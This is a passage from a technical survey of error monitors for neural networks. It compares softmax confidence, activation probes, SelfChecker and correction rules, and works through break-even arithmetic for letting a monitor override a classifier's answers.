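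Overconfidence becomes a problem if it removes the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. This happens when both confidences round to 1, or when a digit classifier assigns as much confidence to a picture of a shoe as to a digit.

### Two benchmarks from 2022

Jaeger and colleagues built the FD-Shifts benchmark to compare methods from four research fields that had rarely been tested against each other. It covers six image datasets and includes errors on familiar images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes (such as an unfamiliar breed of dog) and entirely new classes. No method from the literature beat the softmax confidence across this whole range.

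The results for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 show where the Mahalanobis distance helped. The figures are AURCs multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better:

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
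| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

The distance was better only on two of the three sets of new classes. In those tests, Jaeger and colleagues left out the familiar images that the network had misclassified, to measure only the detection of new classes. Including those images would probably have reduced the distance's lead, since it was worse at finding errors on familiar images.

ConfidNet, a small network that reads activations and estimates the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class, had even less consistent results. It did better than the softmax confidence on images of tissue samples, with an AURC of 5.0 compared to 10.1, but worse on photographs from wildlife cameras, with an AURC of 143 compared to 62.3.

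Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, including chest X-rays, retinal photographs and breast ultrasound images. To keep the comparison fair, they trained the networks with dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) for every score, although only one needed it. Again, no score consistently beat the softmax confidence, and further tests of some scores on two other network designs gave the same result.

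TrustScore, one of the nine, makes the comparison that seemed most promising in "Storing reference patterns and comparing new activations with them" for catching errors. It divides the new activation vector's distance to the nearest stored vector of any other class by its distance to the nearest stored vector of the predicted class. TrustScore did well on some datasets but clearly worse than the softmax confidence on kidney cells and pneumonia X-rays, where the activation vectors of different classes overlapped more. Developers can check for such overlap on the training data before building a distance monitor.

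The softmax confidence was far from good enough, though. Its AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, but at a false alarm rate of 20%, the share of missed errors was still very high on most of them. Both benchmarks also judged the activation scores mainly on their own. They show that these scores were poor replacements for the softmax confidence, which leaves open whether they can add to it. (Neither benchmark included SelfChecker, whose comparison with rival monitors follows in "Deciding whether the monitor may replace the answer".)

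### A second score with its own threshold

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested activation scores alongside the network's softmax confidence. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who criticized OOD detection in 2025.) Their system sets one threshold for the softmax confidence and another for a second score meant to detect unfamiliar inputs. It accepts an answer only if both scores pass, and otherwise raises an alarm.

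Li and colleagues count an accepted answer as an error if it is wrong or if the image is unfamiliar. They define coverage as the share of familiar images accepted. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, such as a strict one for confidence and a loose one for the second score, or the reverse. For each level of coverage, they take the pair with the lowest error rate, then average these error rates to get an AURC for two scores.

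They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-100 and mixed its test images with two kinds of unfamiliar images. The near-OOD images are small photographs of other classes, from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The far-OOD images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and places. These are the AURCs, again multiplied by 1,000:

| Scores | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence alone | 202.6 | 368.1 |
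| Mahalanobis distance alone | 339.5 | 464.7 |
| Nearest neighbors alone | 220.8 | 347.1 |
| Gram features alone | 536.1 | 548.6 |
| Softmax confidence used as both scores | 202.4 | 367.6 |
| Softmax confidence and largest logit | 197.8 | 343.2 |
| Softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance | 201.8 | 355.1 |
| Softmax confidence and nearest neighbors | 197.3 | 334.7 |
| Softmax confidence and Gram features | 201.1 | 313.1 |

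Gram features record how strongly pairs of channels in a layer are active together. They were the best second score on far-OOD images, where they cut the AURC by 15%, but testing them only on their own would have led to their rejection, because they were the worst score in the table when used alone.

On near-OOD images, the best activation score in the table, nearest neighbors, lowered the AURC by only 2.5%. The largest logit did almost as well, so most of this small gain was available from the network's output, without access to internal layers. The largest logit retains the overall strength of the class scores, which the softmax discards. On far-OOD images, Gram features did much better than the largest logit.

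On ImageNet, where Li and colleagues used a larger network, the best second score was instead the Mahalanobis distance. It reduced the AURC from 241.4 to 226.2 on near-OOD images and from 98.1 to 77.3 on far-OOD images, while Gram features made almost no difference. A score that uses only the network's output again came close, at 229.5 and 83.4. It compares the full list of class probabilities with a typical list for each class.

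These AURCs are somewhat optimistic because Li and colleagues chose the best thresholds using the test data. They prove that a second score can then never make the AURC worse, since its threshold can be set so low that it rejects nothing. Even using the softmax confidence as both scores, which adds no information, lowers the AURC slightly, so gains of a fraction of a percent are not evidence that a second score adds information. The best F1, which combines the precision and recall of accepted answers at a single pair of thresholds, changed less than the AURC. Nearest neighbors raised it from 67.4% to 67.7% on near-OOD images, and Gram features raised it from 57.0% to 59.2% on far-OOD images.

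One of the paper's side results, that scores designed for OOD detection do badly as the confidence score, looks like an artifact. With ViM, a score that combines activations and logits, the near-OOD AURC is 198 when ViM is the second score and 673 when it swaps roles with the softmax confidence. But the system accepts an answer only if both scores pass their thresholds, so swapping their roles shouldn't change anything. The difference probably comes from the range of thresholds searched.

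A more realistic experiment tested whether the thresholds carry over to other data. Li and colleagues chose them on CIFAR-100 images mixed with CIFAR-10, then applied them to CIFAR-100 images mixed with handwritten digits. The second score was ReAct, which clips extreme activations before calculating the logits. These are the F1 scores on the new mixture:

| Scores | Thresholds from the old mixture | Best thresholds for the new mixture |
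|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

Two scores still beat the softmax confidence by 1.6 points, but the outdated thresholds lowered their result by 5.9 points. The softmax confidence alone with a good threshold would have beaten the two-score system with outdated thresholds. The best confidence threshold fell from 0.93 to 0.37 between the two mixtures. A builder who adds a second score has one more threshold to keep valid, and may gain more from a good estimate of which unfamiliar inputs to expect than from the second score.

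### A language model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues asked language models whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change, such as an added "not" or two swapped names. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters (learned weights), answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

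A probe on the activations in layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. This looks like strong evidence for internal access, until one checks the logits. The model's margin, which is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO, reached an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. It therefore accounts for about five sixths of the probe's advantage over chance. (Because the model always answered YES, its errors are exactly the invalid conclusions, so these figures also measure error detection.)

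The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. Invalid conclusions mostly had lower margins than valid ones, but every margin was positive, so the model always answered YES. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to about 2.9, calculating it for each argument structure from the other 29. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked just as well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid. The probe was 89.8% accurate, so using the internal activations still had an advantage over correcting the output.

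The advantage was much smaller in larger models:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted margin threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's added value | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 95% interval | 0.057 to 0.096 | 0.001 to 0.019 | 0.000 to 0.019 |

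The 8B model did worse than the 4B model because 113 of its responses contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin directly also solved that problem without internal access. The added value in the table is the difference between the two AUROCs. Villuri and colleagues don't report a combined score, which might do slightly better than the probe.

For the 4B model, the probe correctly judged about 52 (63%) of the 82 conclusions that the model had misjudged. Its overall accuracy was only 1.8 percentage points higher than the model's, so it must have misjudged about 30 conclusions that the model had judged correctly.

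The corrected threshold works only for prompts similar to the one it was fitted on. Across 90 combinations of models, phrasings and answer words, accuracy depended mostly on how far the average margin was from zero. With a threshold fitted on another phrasing, the 0.6B model's accuracy was between 63% and 83%. In one arrangement that used "A" and "B" as answers instead of words like YES and NO, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, meaning it ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. No threshold can fix that, but reversing the sign of the margin would.

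Part of the probe's success came from detecting implausible sentences. When Villuri and colleagues gave a probe only the conclusion, it still reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when it also had the premises. They designed a second task to rule this out. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model has to check a proposed final position. The wrong positions are the correct answers to other lists, so the position alone doesn't indicate whether it is correct, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.5.

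The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin reached an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so the network contained little information about the correct answer. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, which is still low for a monitor. The gain of about 0.12 is the largest in the study and suggests that access to internal activations helps most when the network has computed part of the answer but little of it reaches the output.

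### Answers that look wrong

When a language model writes out its answer, its errors may be visible in the text. Villuri and colleagues also had models write the conclusions themselves, and compared probes with ten simple features of the text, such as length, format and completeness. Two stronger language models judged which conclusions were correct. For the 4B model, the text features reached an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading and 0.970 under lenient grading, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the probe. Wrong conclusions were often fragments, so a reader could often spot them without looking inside the network.

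The labels can also create a false result. If a conclusion counts as correct when it contains certain keywords, a probe can succeed by detecting features of the wording. With such labels, the probe appeared almost as good as the text features, scoring 0.856 against 0.870.

Kirin's study, first posted in July 2026 and rewritten by November, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It examines Ouro-RLTT, a looped language model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token (a word or part of a word). A probe read the activations during the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, before the model had stated an answer, and predicted whether the final answer would be right. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with only 0.515 for the baseline, which was the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote.

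The large gain of 0.243 shrank to 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109) when Kirin tested 1,164 harder puzzles with a better baseline. The new baseline also included the prompt's length, the number of steps in the proof and other features of the puzzle. It reached 0.681, the probe 0.683 and the combination 0.734. The baseline was slightly stronger than one a builder could use, because it included which option was correct, information no deployed monitor would have. Still, the puzzle's difficulty predicted much of what the probe had predicted.

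Kirin removed the effect of difficulty entirely by comparing right and wrong answers to the same puzzle. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline, so it detected more than difficulty. But a simple classifier given only the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so the information was also in the visible text. The probe was right in 53% of pairs on school mathematics problems, and in 57% on the logic puzzles in a related model, but both intervals included the 50% expected by chance.

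### A baseline that is suspiciously weak

The other July 2026 study, by Arunan, tested an activation monitor on CIFAR-10 and found that softmax confidence barely beat chance. Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 93.7% for softmax confidence on the same dataset, with a network of about the same accuracy (94%). Arunan's other baselines were also close to chance or below it: 52.9% for the energy score, 50.2% for a group of three networks and 32.7% for the Mahalanobis distance. Because so many established methods failed at once, a fault in the test is more likely than a weakness they all share. Only the best of the monitor's three training runs (96.2%) would have beaten a baseline of 93.7%.

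Arunan attributes the monitor's success to "spectral drift", a change in the frequency pattern of the activations from one layer to the next. The drift averaged 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for right ones. If both groups follow bell curves, a random wrong answer has more drift than a random right one only about 55% of the time. Removing the frequency features that measure this drift raised the AUROC of one run from 90.9% to 95.8%, so the drift can't explain that run's success. With a smaller network, the monitor scored 51.9%.

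Arunan also trained and evaluated the monitor on the network's errors from the validation set. The paper doesn't describe keeping the training and evaluation errors separate, so the monitor may have memorized some of the images. It also doesn't compare the monitor with the logit margin or test it in combination with the softmax confidence. Before trusting a monitor's advantage, a builder should check that the baseline reaches roughly the values that others have measured.

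### Where internal access pays

For ordinary errors on familiar images, the evidence favors starting with the softmax confidence, the logit margin and the largest logit, then improving the network. Li and colleagues improved theirs with SURE+, a training method that blends and distorts training images and averages the network's weights over time. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With softmax confidence as the only score, it cut near-OOD AURC from 202.4 to 173.5, several times the gain from adding any second score. Adding nearest neighbors to the improved network made no difference on near-OOD images.

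An activation score is more useful if the system will receive images that look very different from its training data. In the same improved network, the nearest-neighbor score reduced the far-OOD AURC from 314 to 253. Li and colleagues didn't include a simple check of the image, such as its brightness or how many edges it has, and such a check might catch many of the same inputs with less computation. Scores that measure how an answer reacts to small changes in the input should also be compared with a simple image check (see "Checking a recommendation against the decision").

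For a language model that gives yes-or-no verdicts, the first step is to fit a threshold to its margin for each prompt. This requires only the output probabilities, which are easier to get than activations. A probe is worth trying if the model is small or can only partly do the task. The largest model in Villuri and colleagues' study had 8 billion parameters, and all the tasks were artificial, so the tiny gain at that size may not hold for larger models or messier questions.

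A probe can also be useful because it can run before the network finishes its answer. When Kirin used a probe that read the reasoning up to the final answer line to select 70% of the answers, 92.6% of those were correct, compared with 88.4% when selecting by only the text's length and token probabilities. But in one audit, more than half of the answers had already stated the right conclusion before that line, so the probe may partly have been checking a finished answer. The probe that read only the first 48 tokens added nothing measurable to a baseline that included how well four complete answers to the same question agreed. Using it to stop unpromising attempts early could still save computation. Kirin tried this on 180 harder puzzles, keeping two of six attempts after 80 tokens, and the final answer was right 45.6% of the time. Completing three attempts and choosing among them with the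 same probe gave 40.6%, but the difference was within the margin of error, and stopping early would have used slightly more tokens.

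## Deciding whether the monitor may replace the answer

An alarm marks an answer as doubtful but doesn't supply a better one. If no person, second sensor or safe fallback is available, a builder may want the monitor to replace the network's answer with its own. Overriding can improve accuracy only if the activations hold information about the right answer that the network's output doesn't reflect, and the monitor can use that information without making too many right answers wrong.

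### Right answers in earlier layers

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, tested whether image networks sometimes reach the right answer early and then change to a wrong one. They attached six small classifiers to the inner layers of trained networks, at points between 15% and 90% of the way through the computation. Each classifier predicts a class from a single layer's activations. They trained only these classifiers and left the network's weights unchanged.

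For up to about half of a network's errors, at least one inner classifier gave the right answer. VGG-16, one of the four networks tested, correctly classified 58.6% of the pictures in Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. If an inner classifier gave the right answer for half of its errors, a monitor that always chose the right layer to follow could raise accuracy to about 79% by overriding the network's answers.

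The difficulty is that nobody knows which layer to follow. The simplest rule is to always follow the most accurate inner classifier. These are the accuracies on Tiny ImageNet:

| Network | Final answer | Best inner classifier |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 58.6% | 59.3% |
| ResNet-56 | 53.9% | 50.1% |
| Wide ResNet | 60.3% | 54.6% |
| MobileNet | 59.3% | 58.3% |

Only VGG-16 would gain, and by less than a point. The other three would lose accuracy, because an inner layer that corrects some errors also gets many images wrong that the final layer gets right. (When Kaya and colleagues retrained the networks together with their inner classifiers, the best inner classifier beat the original network in all four cases. But that produces a new network, not a monitor for an existing one.)

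Part of the effect could also be coincidence. If six classifiers guessed independently at random, at least one would be right 47% of the time with ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, but only 3% of the time with 200 classes, as in Tiny ImageNet. A correct answer from some layer is therefore weak evidence on CIFAR-10 and much stronger evidence on Tiny ImageNet.

Kaya and colleagues also tried using the answer from the first inner classifier whose confidence exceeded a threshold. This saved a lot of computation and raised accuracy by up to 8%. On a network with a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker had planted during training, it raised accuracy on the attacker's inputs from 12% to 84%. Ordinary errors were harder to correct. When the inner classifiers disagree, those with the right answer tend to have low confidence, so the image continues to the final layer. Disagreement was still a useful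 warning sign, and its normalized score averaged 0.7 for wrong answers and −0.3 for right ones.

### Answering from stored neighbors

A monitor can pool evidence from all layers instead of relying on one. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), Papernot and McDaniel compare an input's activations at each layer with those of the training images, then classify the input by the labels of its nearest neighbors. The method also rates how well the training data supports each classification. As *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) describes it, the method counts the neighbors outside the majority class and compares that count with the counts for a separate calibration set.

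Suppose the method looks up five neighbors in each of three layers, and 11 of the 15 are 6s. It answers "6", and the other four neighbors are from other classes. If 30% of the calibration images had four or more neighbors from other classes, the answer's credibility is about 0.3. Credibility is a conformal p-value like those in "Setting the alarm threshold and keeping it valid", and a low value can serve as an alarm.

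Deep k-Nearest Neighbors supplies its own answer for every input, not only those that raise an alarm. It is a second classifier built on the network's features, so a builder can judge it by comparing its accuracy with the network's on the same test images. Xiao and colleagues consider nearest-neighbor methods too computationally demanding for large datasets and networks. Fast approximate search weakens that objection, although the method must still store vectors for every layer.

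### How SelfChecker arrives at a recommendation

SelfChecker replaces an answer only after an alarm. Its setup has three steps.

The builder first estimates, for every class and every layer, how densely the training images fill each region of activation space. SelfChecker averages each channel of a convolutional layer into one number and drops neurons that hardly vary. It then uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each stored value and adds the curves up. For a single neuron with m stored values v_i, the density at a new value v is

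f(v) = (1 / (m × h)) × sum of K((v − v_i) / h)

where K is the standard bell curve and h, the bandwidth, sets the width of the curves. If the stored values are 2, 3 and 4 for cats and 5, 6 and 7 for dogs, and h is 1, a new value of 4.2 has a density of 0.21 for "cat" and 0.13 for "dog". The layer's vote is the class with the highest density, here "cat".

A layer always votes for some class, even if the density is tiny for all of them, so SelfChecker cannot indicate that an input belongs to none of the classes. Xiao and colleagues assume that inputs in deployment resemble the training data, and suggest first running a detector for unfamiliar inputs.

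The second step is to choose which layers vote on the alarm. For each class, SelfChecker takes the validation images that the network assigned to that class, tries every combination of layers, and keeps the one whose alarms have the highest F1 score. In use, it provisionally flags an error if at least half of the selected layers vote against the network's answer.

The choice of layers affects how many errors SelfChecker catches and how many false alarms it raises. With VGG-16 on Fashion-MNIST, a version without the final check caught 317 errors with 329 false alarms when it used the selected layers. With all 16 layers it caught only 209 errors, with 230 false alarms, and with randomly chosen layers, equal in number to the selected ones, it caught 280, with 482 false alarms. But a network with 20 layers has more than a million combinations of layers, and the validation set for CIFAR-100 has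 only about 100 images per class. The combination that scores best on so few images is likely to do so partly by luck.

In the third step, SelfChecker prepares its recommendations. For each pair of a network answer and a possible true class, it selects another combination of layers that best identifies the true class on validation images. In use, it multiplies the share of those layers that predict the class by a weight, which is high if the mix-up was common in the validation data and the layers identified it accurately. SelfChecker recommends the class with the highest product and raises the final alarm only if that class differs from the network's answer (see "Checking a recommendation against the decision").

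SelfChecker calculates the weight for the network's own answer differently from the weights for other classes, which is questionable. Suppose it flags 100 validation images that the network labeled "1", of which 40 really are 1s, 45 are 7s and 15 are other digits. For the network's own answer, SelfChecker divides by all 100 images, which gives 0.40. For the other classes, it divides by only the 60 real errors, so "7" gets 0.75. It then multiplies both by the accuracy of the layers. The weights strongly favor changing the answer, even though 1s and 7s are almost equally common among the flagged images.

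### SelfChecker's alarms

Xiao and colleagues tested SelfChecker on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using three network designs in ten combinations. Averaged over the ten, the results were:

| Monitor | Detection rate | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 60.56% | 2.04% | 68.07% |
| DISSECTOR | 60.13% | 7.7% | 57.83% |
| ConfidNet | 54.30% | 4.0% | 59.30% |
| SelfOracle | 10.65% | 5.3% | 10.25% |

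DISSECTOR, which trains extra classifiers on inner layers, detects about as many errors as SelfChecker but raises almost four times as many false alarms. SelfOracle was at a disadvantage because it was designed for video, where consecutive frames are similar. SelfChecker's results varied widely around their averages, with detection rates from 42% to 84% and false alarm rates from 0.2% to 7.1%.

The comparison omits softmax confidence with a threshold. Xiao and colleagues dismiss softmax confidence because 75% of VGG-16's errors on CIFAR-10 had a confidence above 70%, but overconfident scores can still rank errors below correct answers. SelfChecker beat ConfidNet, but ConfidNet had no consistent advantage over softmax confidence in the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues. It is therefore unknown whether SelfChecker's alarms beat a softmax threshold, the alternative that needs the least computation.

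### When overriding improves accuracy

Suppose a monitor raises J justified alarms and F false ones, and its recommendation is right for a share r of the justified ones. If the system overrides the network at every alarm, it repairs r × J wrong answers. It also spoils all F right answers, because SelfChecker's recommendation always differs from the network's answer and must be wrong wherever the network was right. Overriding raises accuracy only if

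r × J > F, or equivalently r > F / J

The monitor's recommendation must be right more often than the network's answer on the inputs that raise an alarm. The monitor in the first section has 30 justified alarms and 10 false ones, so more than a third of its recommendations on the justified alarms must be right.

The break-even point for overriding every alarm depends only on alarm precision. At a precision of 90%, the monitor's recommendations must be right on 11% of justified alarms to break even. At 80% they must be right on 25%, and at 50% or less overriding every alarm can't improve accuracy. Precision tends to fall as the network improves, so a more accurate network is harder to correct.

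When there are only two classes, switching a wrong answer always corrects it, so a monitor that replaces the answers it flags raises accuracy if its precision is above 50%. This is why the probe of Villuri and colleagues could improve a language model's YES and NO answers, correcting about 52 wrong answers while changing about 30 right ones to wrong.

SelfChecker's recommendations raised accuracy by an average of 0.14 percentage points on the datasets with ten classes and lowered it by 0.65 points on CIFAR-100. Xiao and colleagues don't report how often the recommendations on justified alarms were right, but this follows from their published error rates, alarm rates and accuracies. Each test set has 10,000 images:

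| Dataset and network | Justified alarms | False alarms | Share needed | Share reached | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvNet | 40 | 23 | 58% | 60% | +0.01 |
| MNIST, VGG-16 | 84 | 31 | 37% | 77% | +0.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvNet | 327 | 47 | 14% | 21% | +0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG-16 | 293 | 81 | 28% | 29% | +0.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-20 | 376 | 91 | 24% | 26% | +0.06 |
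| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 1,210 | 164 | 14% | 15% | +0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 386 | 107 | 28% | 34% | +0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 413 | 59 | 14% | 15% | +0.03 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2,797 | 439 | 16% | 13% | −0.63 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 2,468 | 493 | 20% | 17% | −0.67 |

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, overriding spoiled 493 right answers, so to break even it had to correct 493 of the 2,468 wrong answers that the monitor flagged, or 20.0%. Accuracy fell from 69.52% to 68.85%, a net loss of 67 images, so overriding must have corrected only 426, or 17.3%. For the same network design on Fashion-MNIST, the break-even point was 91 of 376, or 24.2%. The net gain of six images means that overriding corrected 97, or 25.8%.

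Most of the gains are tiny. If the monitor corrects 97 answers and spoils 91 in a single test, the net gain of six has a margin of error of about ±27. All eight changes on ten-class datasets are positive, so a small benefit is likely, but only VGG-16's gain on MNIST is clear on its own. ResNet-20's drop in correct answers on CIFAR-100 just exceeds its margin of error of about ±59 images.

SelfChecker's recommendations are surprisingly poor. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they repaired only 15% of the errors with two of the three networks, while a random choice among the other nine classes would repair 11%. The network's own second choice, the class with the second-highest logit, would be a more demanding comparison. Xiao and colleagues don't report it, but anyone building a monitor can calculate it from the logits the network already produces, and the monitor's recommendations are useful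 only if they repair more errors than that second choice would.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the accuracy losses on CIFAR-100 to the difficulty of picking the right class out of 100 and to the small number of validation images per class. They found that recommendations helped with more than 200 images per class. The table suggests that false alarms matter just as much. The recommendations for ResNet-20 were right slightly more often on CIFAR-100 (17%) than on CIFAR-10 (15%), but they lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 because there were more false alarms for each justified one.

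The alarms on CIFAR-100 were still useful for discarding answers. If the system discards the 2,961 ResNet-20 answers that the monitor flagged, it keeps 7,039, of which 580 (8.2%) are wrong. The error rate is 30.5% without the monitor and 31.2% when the monitor replaces the flagged answers.

A builder can let the monitor override the network for some groups of alarms and not others. For each group, such as the alarms where the network answered "1" and the monitor recommends "7", the builder counts how often the recommendation was right and how often the network was right, using labeled data that played no part in building the monitor. The monitor replaces the network's answer only in groups where its recommendation was right more often. Small groups need a clear margin, because when many groups are tested, some will pass by luck.

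### Recommending an answer from a cleaned-up image

A later version, SelfChecker++, keeps the alarm but recommends classes differently. In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues train a generator, a second network that turns lists of random numbers into images resembling the training data. After an alarm, SelfChecker++ searches for the list that produces the image closest to the input. It then runs the original classifier on that image and recommends the resulting class. In one example, the classifier mistook a crooked 7 for a 1 but classified the generator's straighter version correctly.

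SelfChecker++ has a published detection rate of 63.10% and a false alarm rate of 5.77%, almost three times that of SelfChecker. The false alarm rate is higher because the average includes two additional networks, one of which, a small network that correctly classifies only 44% of CIFAR-100, has a false alarm rate of 48.46%. The ten original results are unchanged.

To test the recommendations, Xiao and colleagues mixed ordinary test images with adversarial ones made by four attack methods. These are the average accuracies over the four:

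| Dataset | Network alone | With SelfChecker | With SelfChecker++ | Generated images for every input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 51.6% | 54.5% | 83.9% | 73.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 46.3% | 48.8% | 67.7% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.2% | 50.2% | 57.1% | 27.2% |

Over all three datasets, SelfChecker++ raised accuracy from 48.68% to 69.57%, and the last column shows that the alarm contributes to this improvement. On CIFAR-10, the generator loses so much detail that using its images for every input nearly halves the accuracy, but accuracy rises when they are used only after an alarm.

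But about half of the answers in these mixtures were wrong, which makes overriding easy. The average detection rate was 70.09% and the false alarm rate 4.05%. At those rates, there are about 6 false alarms for every 100 justified ones when half of the answers are wrong, and about 110 when 5% are wrong. Xiao and colleagues give no accuracy for SelfChecker++ on unaltered images alone, so their results don't show whether it would help or harm a system that rarely faces attacks. The attacks also target only the classifier, and an attacker who knows about SelfChecker++ might get past both the classifier and the monitor.

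SelfChecker++ has one advantage over its predecessor when an alarm is false. The classifier may give the generated image the same answer as the original, and then the right answer survives. If s is the share of false alarms on which the recommendation differs from the network's answer, the break-even rule becomes

r > s × F / J

The drawback is the time these methods take. SelfChecker takes 26 to 43 milliseconds per image, depending on the network. After an alarm, SelfChecker++ takes 68 to 259 milliseconds, most of it for the search.

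### Why detection is easier than correction

A monitor can correctly flag an answer as doubtful without being able to supply a better one. Suppose the network cannot distinguish between the images in a flagged group and labels them all "cat", but 40% are cats, 35% are dogs and 25% are foxes. The flag is correct for 60% of the images. Yet "cat" is still the best single answer, because changing it to "dog" would correct 35 answers in every 100 and make 40 correct ones wrong. Improving on "cat" would require new information that separates the dogs from the cats.

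Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, use this kind of case to explain why detection often seemed easier than correction in their group's earlier work. They study rules that change answer a to answer b whenever some warning condition c holds, and prove a limit on what such rules can achieve. If

P(b is right | network answered a and c holds) ≤ P(b is right | network answered b)

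then applying the rule can't raise the precision of class b, the share of "b" answers that are right. The reason is that the new precision is a weighted average of the two probabilities. The theorem assumes nothing about where the condition comes from, so it also covers monitors of activations. The proof does add up the two groups of inputs, which is valid only if they don't overlap. A classifier that gives one answer per input always meets this requirement, but the networks in the paper may give several labels at once.

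The theorem is about the precision of one class, and overall accuracy can rise even when that precision falls. For example, if a network labels 200 pictures of cars "Dodge" and 160 of them are Dodges, its precision for that class is 80%. Suppose the monitor then flags 50 pictures that the network labeled "Toyota", of which 25 are Dodges, 15 are Toyotas and 10 are other makes. Changing all 50 labels to "Dodge" lowers the precision for Dodge to 185 out of 250, or 74%. But it corrects 25 labels and makes 15 wrong, so the number of correct labels rises by ten.

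A builder who cares about overall accuracy should therefore use the break-even rule. The condition in the theorem suits a system where wrongly answering b is especially harmful, for example if b is "no obstacle".

The group's earlier system used the stricter condition. In *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*, Xi, Scaria and colleagues (2023) corrected networks that infer from GPS tracks whether someone is walking, cycling, driving or taking a bus or train. Their warning conditions came from separate classifiers for each kind of movement and from limits on speed, not from activations. They kept a rule for changing answers to a given class only if, on the data used to learn the rules, it was right more often than the network's own answers for that class.

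Overall accuracy rose from 75.1% to 76.3% for one network and from 74.7% to 76.0% for another. For the third it stayed at 75.5%, even though the rules detected 98.2% of that network's errors with a precision of 98.7%. At that precision, replacing every flagged answer would raise accuracy if the replacements were right for more than about 1.3% of the errors flagged, and random guesses among the other four classes would be right for about 25%. Probably few or no correction rules passed the strict condition, so the system flagged the errors without relabeling them. Protecting the precision of each class can therefore mean giving up many corrections that would have raised overall accuracy.

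### Asking a language model to try again

With a language model, the monitor can flag a doubtful step and the system can prompt the model to redo it, so the monitor doesn't have to supply the new answer.

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) first had Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, add pairs of three-digit numbers. They trained probes on its activations at the equals sign, just before it writes its answer. One kind of probe predicted the first digit of the model's answer, and another predicted the first digit of the correct answer. Both were more than 90% accurate in the last layers, although the sums were chosen so that the model got half of them wrong. If the two predictions differ, the model is probably about to make a mistake. Most of the error detectors that compared these predictions, or were trained directly on right and wrong answers,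 were also more than 90% accurate.

The probe that predicts the right answer might have learned to do the addition itself. To check, Sun and colleagues trained probes on an early layer, and these read the digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. A probe that could add should therefore have predicted the sum from early layers too, but it succeeded only in later ones. They tentatively conclude that the probe refines partial and noisy information about the result that the model doesn't fully use. They cite similar findings, by Orgad and colleagues among others, that language models often encode the right answer while giving a wrong one.

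Replacing the model's digit with the probe's would raise accuracy on this balanced set from 50% to about 90%. But if the model were right 97% of the time and the probe stayed at 90%, replacing every digit would more than triple the number of errors.

Sun and colleagues chose the more careful option of having the model redo flagged steps. They applied a detector trained on plain sums to 685 steps from word problems that need only addition. It flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. Before each redo, they added a short message that the step looked suspicious. The best wordings corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 right steps unchanged. A more forceful wording corrected only 16 and made one right step wrong.

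A monitor that replaced all 200 answers would need to be right on 22 / 178, or 12.4%, of the wrong steps to break even, so a success rate of 11.8% would cause a small loss. Asking the model again gained 21 steps at the same success rate, because the model repeated all its right answers (s was zero). But the test included only 22 right steps, so the true share of right answers that the model would spoil could be as high as 15%. The benefit was also modest, since 157 of the detected errors remained. A builder who copies this method should also have the model redo some randomly chosen steps, to find out how much of the gain comes from the probe.

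### Probes tested only on errors

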